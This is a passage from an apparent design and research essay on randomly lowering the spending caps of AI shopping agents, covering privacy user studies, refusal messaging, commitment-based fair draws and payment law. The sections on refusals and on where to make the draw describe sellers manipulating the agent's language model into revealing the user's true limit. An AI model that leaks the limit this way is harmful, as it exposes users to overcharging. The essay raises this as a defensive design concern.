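Two of the 15 helped write the paper, and nobody was spending their own money. Still, the result suggests that a single price limit captures only part of what a user has authorised. Someone may be happy to pay $190 for returnable headphones but want the agent to ask before paying $120 for a pair on final sale. A random cut to the limit treats both purchases alike. An agent that learned each user's preferences could handle them better, but it would be harder to predict unless the software showed the user the rule it had learned.

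### How people understand deliberate randomness

The closest evidence on how users might react to a random cap comes from privacy research on whether people will share data that software disguises. In *Towards Understanding Differential Privacy*, Bullek, Garboski and colleagues (2017) asked 228 Americans sensitive questions about drugs, sex and cheating for an imaginary Facebook feature. A virtual spinner determined whether they should answer truthfully, say "yes" or say "no". Each participant used three spinners, which required the truth 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, and then chose one for a final question.

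More than three-quarters chose the 40% spinner, which gave the most privacy. The next most popular was the 80% spinner, which gave the least. Several people who chose it said they didn't like to lie, even at random and for their own protection. Some users may feel the same about showing a seller a cap of $177 when they would pay $200. A designer can tell them that the cap is not a lie, because the agent will refuse to pay more than $177.

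Participants in this study could see the noise, and most wanted more of it, but they had trouble judging how much they were getting. Their ratings of the 40% and 60% spinners differed by a statistically significant but tiny amount. A user might likewise see little difference between cuts of up to $20 and cuts of up to $40, although the second can block twice as many purchases.

People are also unreliable at carrying out the randomisation themselves. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Spinner-based Randomized-Response Differential Privacy Communication* (Ko, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2023) found that many participants didn't follow the spinner's instructions. The study was small and exploratory, with 20 people in each of three groups, but it is a good reason to let software make the draw. Noise can also make people less candid. Nine experiments in *When and why randomized response techniques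 (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) showed that respondents may worry that others will misread an innocent answer as an admission. Randomised response then produced lower estimates of sensitive behaviour than asking directly.

Naming the technique doesn't help much. In *I need a better description*, Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021) condensed 76 public descriptions of differential privacy into six typical ones. They asked 1,208 people to imagine sharing their salary or medical records, and showed most of them one of the six. Every description made people expect more protection against at least one kind of leak, but none made them significantly more willing to share.

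Some of the added confidence was misplaced. The description that emphasised low risk made the odds of people expecting protection from hackers about 2.6 times as high. That expectation is correct if the software adds noise on the user's device, but wrong if a company stores the exact data and adds noise only when it publishes results. None of the six descriptions explained which system was used. A marketplace that shows its merchants only a noisy cap should therefore tell the user that the marketplace itself can still read the exact $200 limit.

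Explaining the odds works better. In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) asked 963 people to imagine criticising their manager in a workplace survey. The manager would see only a noisy count of the complaints, but might guess who had complained and retaliate. One group read a sentence giving the odds that the manager would suspect them. For epsilon 0.5, the odds were 61 out of 100 if they complained and 39 out of 100 if they didn't. A second group read the same sentence and saw the odds as rows of icons, and a third saw five examples of the noisy count for each choice.

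The researchers tested understanding with two true-or-false questions. The odds of a better score were 4.7 times as high with the text as with the examples, and 7.6 times as high with the icons. Yet the people who saw examples were the most willing to share their data. A company that chose the explanation that led the most users to agree to the scheme could end up with the one they understood least. None of the explanations made people feel they understood the protection better than a standard description without epsilon did, so a designer should test what users know as well as ask whether the screen was clear.

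All these studies are about sharing data, so no participant had a purchase refused because of noise. A user who welcomes noise in a survey may switch it off after the first refusal. A pilot should therefore measure how people feel about the scheme after it has blocked a purchase they wanted.

### What to tell the user at the start

The setup screen can apply the odds result directly. For a random cut of up to $40, it could read:

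"Your limit is $200, and your agent will never pay more than that. To make it harder for sellers to charge you the full amount, we lower your limit by a random amount of up to $40. Your agent would miss about 25 out of 100 purchases at $170, and about 75 out of 100 at $190."

The same screen should have an off switch. If the draw is persistent, the screen should replace the odds with the result: "For these headphones, your agent can pay up to $177." A list of example caps, such as $163, $177 and $192, would be less useful than stating the odds, because users would have to work out the odds themselves.

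Telling users the range doesn't weaken the scheme, because the earlier calculations already assume that sellers know it.

Users also need an explanation of what calibrated noise hides. Suppose the noise is two-sided with a scale of $20, and a seller is trying to work out whether the limit is $180 or $200. By Nanayakkara and colleagues' method, a seller who sees the cap would guess $200 in about 70 cases out of 100 if the limit is $200, and in about 30 out of 100 if it is $180. This is easier to understand than "epsilon 1 for $20 differences", though it doesn't tell the user whether they will pay less.

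Reviewers also need the technical figures. Experts consulted for *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study of privacy labels for differential privacy, agreed that a label should include epsilon, delta and other measures of privacy loss. A label for a spending cap would also have to give the dollar difference that the noise hides and how often the software draws a new random value. These figures fit better on a details page than on the setup screen.

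### What a refusal can say

A clear explanation of a refusal can reveal the user's spending cap to a seller. AP2's error receipts can include a plain-language description. If the description is "$185 exceeds the maximum of $177", the agent has the cap in its working text, and a seller who keeps asking why the deal fell through may get the agent to reveal it. The software should therefore send different messages to different recipients.

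| Recipient | What the message can contain |
|---|---|
| Seller | Nothing beyond the abandoned checkout |
| Agent | An instruction not to buy at this price, with no amount or reason |
| User, on a screen the agent can't read | The price, the true limit, the random cut and the effective cap |
| Staff handling a complaint | The same details and the record of the draw |

The message to the user could read, "We didn't buy the headphones at $185. Your limit is $200, but the random cut lowered it to $177. Nothing was charged." If the user asks the agent what went wrong, the agent should direct them to this message, because anything the user pastes into the chat can also reach the seller.

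This separation helps only if the bargaining model can't read the cap. AP2's shopping agent stores the user's mandates, so a developer has to keep them in ordinary code and give the language model only the answers it needs.

The agent also needs enough information to choose its next step when a purchase fails. If every failure looks the same, it may try another card when the price was too high, or another shop when the card was the problem. The software can return an instruction to use another card or look elsewhere without giving the reason. "Look elsewhere" still suggests that the price was too high, but it doesn't reveal by how much.

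### Where to make the draw

The software can make the cut before the user signs the mandate, or apply it later beneath a signed cap of $200.

If the app lowers the cap before the user signs, the user sees both $200 and $177 and signs a mandate for $177. In AP2, this happens on the trusted surface, outside the language model. The credential provider then enforces the $177 limit, so a manipulated agent can't get a $185 payment through. The $200 cap remains a private setting in the user's app and authorises nothing by itself. If the user wants to exempt shops with posted prices from the noise, the app needs a second mandate for those shops with a maximum of $200.

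If the software applies the cut after the user signs for $200, the code that guards the agent's signing key blocks any payment above $177. The same code can allow a posted price of $185 without a second mandate. If the code fails, the agent might pay $200, which the user has authorised. However, the credential provider can read the $200, so this arrangement is useless against a marketplace that runs the user's wallet. Signing for $177 hides the true limit from that marketplace, but the marketplace can still charge $177.

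In both arrangements, the language model should have no part in the draw. A model that makes the draw would have the true limit in its context, and a seller could manipulate it into revealing that limit or choosing a small cut. For the same reason, AP2 requires deterministic code for all checks. A random cap can still meet this requirement, because ordinary code can take a number from a secure random generator, store it and compare every price with the resulting cap in the same way.

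Units need checking too. AP2 defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition is 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one program writes a cap of 17,700 in cents and another reads it as dollars, the cap becomes a hundred times too high.

### How to prove that the draw was fair

A user can't tell from one number whether the provider drew the cap honestly. A cap of $177 is as likely as any other, and the provider may have a reason to cheat. If it earns commission on each sale, it makes more money when the random cuts to the cap are small. It can also blame the noise when a bug stops its agent from buying something.

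A commitment solves the first problem. Before the draw, the provider picks a long random string and sends a hash of it to the user's device. The device replies with its own random string. The software combines the two strings to compute a cut between $0 and $40. The provider then reveals its string, and the device checks it against the hash and repeats the calculation. Neither side can steer the result, because each chose its string without knowing the other's. The provider could still abandon a draw it doesn't like, so the device should keep a record of unfinished draws.

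Auditors can also look for bias across many users. If cuts are spread evenly between $0 and $40, their expected average is $20, and the average of 10,000 cuts will be within about 23 cents of that 95% of the time. An average of $18 would be clear evidence that the draws were faulty or rigged.

For each purchase, the log should contain the true limit, the range of possible cuts, the cut drawn, every price the software compared with the cap, and the answer it gave. This stops the provider from blaming the noise for other failures. Sellers must never see the log, because they could add the $23 cut to the $177 cap to get the true limit of $200.

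A dispute with a seller rarely depends on the draw. If the user says that the agent overpaid, AP2's mandates and receipts show the signed maximum and the amount paid. The draw matters when the user complains to the agent's provider about a purchase that didn't happen. AP2 has no record of a purchase that the software blocked before presenting a mandate, so the provider's log may be the only evidence.

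### What payment law requires

Lowering the cap without telling the user is mainly a disclosure problem. It doesn't make any payment unauthorised, because every payment stays within the amount the user authorised. Noise that raises the cap can make a payment unauthorised by letting it exceed that amount. The rules in the EU, the US and the UK predate shopping agents, and it is partly unsettled how they apply to an agent that buys while the user is away.

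In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive requires strong customer authentication for most online payments, which means two independent checks, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The payer must also see the amount and the payee, and the approval lapses if either changes. A user who confirms a $160 checkout meets this requirement, but one who signs an open mandate for up to $200 at any of several shops has approved neither an exact amount nor a single payee.

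Payments that a merchant initiates under an earlier mandate work differently, because the payer normally authenticates only when setting up the mandate. It is unclear whether an agent's purchase counts as merchant-initiated, since the agent acts for the buyer. Randomly lowering the cap doesn't affect this, because a mandate for up to $177 is no more exact than one for up to $200.

The cut could affect refunds. A payer who authorised a merchant-initiated payment without an exact amount can claim a refund within eight weeks if the charge is more than they could reasonably have expected. Someone who signed for $200 but whose app showed a maximum of $177 could argue for a refund of a $195 charge, so a provider that shows the effective cap should be ready to honour it.

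EU and UK rules also require a payment provider that refuses a payment order to notify the user and, where possible, give the reason. This duty probably applies if a credential provider is a regulated payment provider and rejects a $185 payment because of the noisy cap. It probably doesn't apply if the agent's software abandons the purchase before anyone has ordered a payment, although the user needs the explanation just as much.

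In the US, Regulation E covers electronic payments from bank accounts, including debit card payments but not credit card payments. Its rules on preauthorised transfers apply to payments that recur at regular intervals, so they would cover a monthly coffee order but not a single purchase of headphones. If the amount varies, the payee or the bank must tell the customer the new amount at least ten days ahead. The customer can choose to be told only about payments outside an agreed range.

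That range could reveal the cap to the payee, who often sends the notices and so has to know the range. If a user with a $60 limit for coffee asks for notices only above $60, the seller learns the limit. According to the official commentary, the range should be one the customer could anticipate, such as the range between the highest and lowest gas bills of the year. A range based on past coffee prices would follow that advice without revealing the limit.

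Under Regulation E, the user may also have to pay the excess when noise raises a spending cap above the limit they set. According to the commentary, a customer who gives someone else the means to pay is liable if that person exceeds their authority, until the customer tells the bank to stop them. Whether this applies to software is unsettled. If it does, a user whose agent paid $212 on a $200 limit might have no claim against the bank and would have to seek the money from the agent's provider.

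The UK's variable recurring payments come closest to a spending cap. The customer agrees to a maximum for each payment and a maximum total for a period, such as a month, and authenticates once with their bank. A payment company can then start payments within those limits, and the bank refuses any that exceed them. If the software makes the random cut before the customer consents, the bank can enforce the £177 limit. Each new draw would require the customer to consent again, which is another practical reason to draw once and keep the result.

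General consumer law covers the remaining cases. The EU, the UK and the US all prohibit businesses from misleading consumers in ways that affect their decisions, and some omissions count as misleading. If a provider randomly lowers a $200 cap, "your agent can spend up to $200" is still true, but it leaves out something the user would want to know. "Your agent will buy these headphones if the price falls below $200" is false, because the agent can't buy them at a price between the lowered cap and $200.
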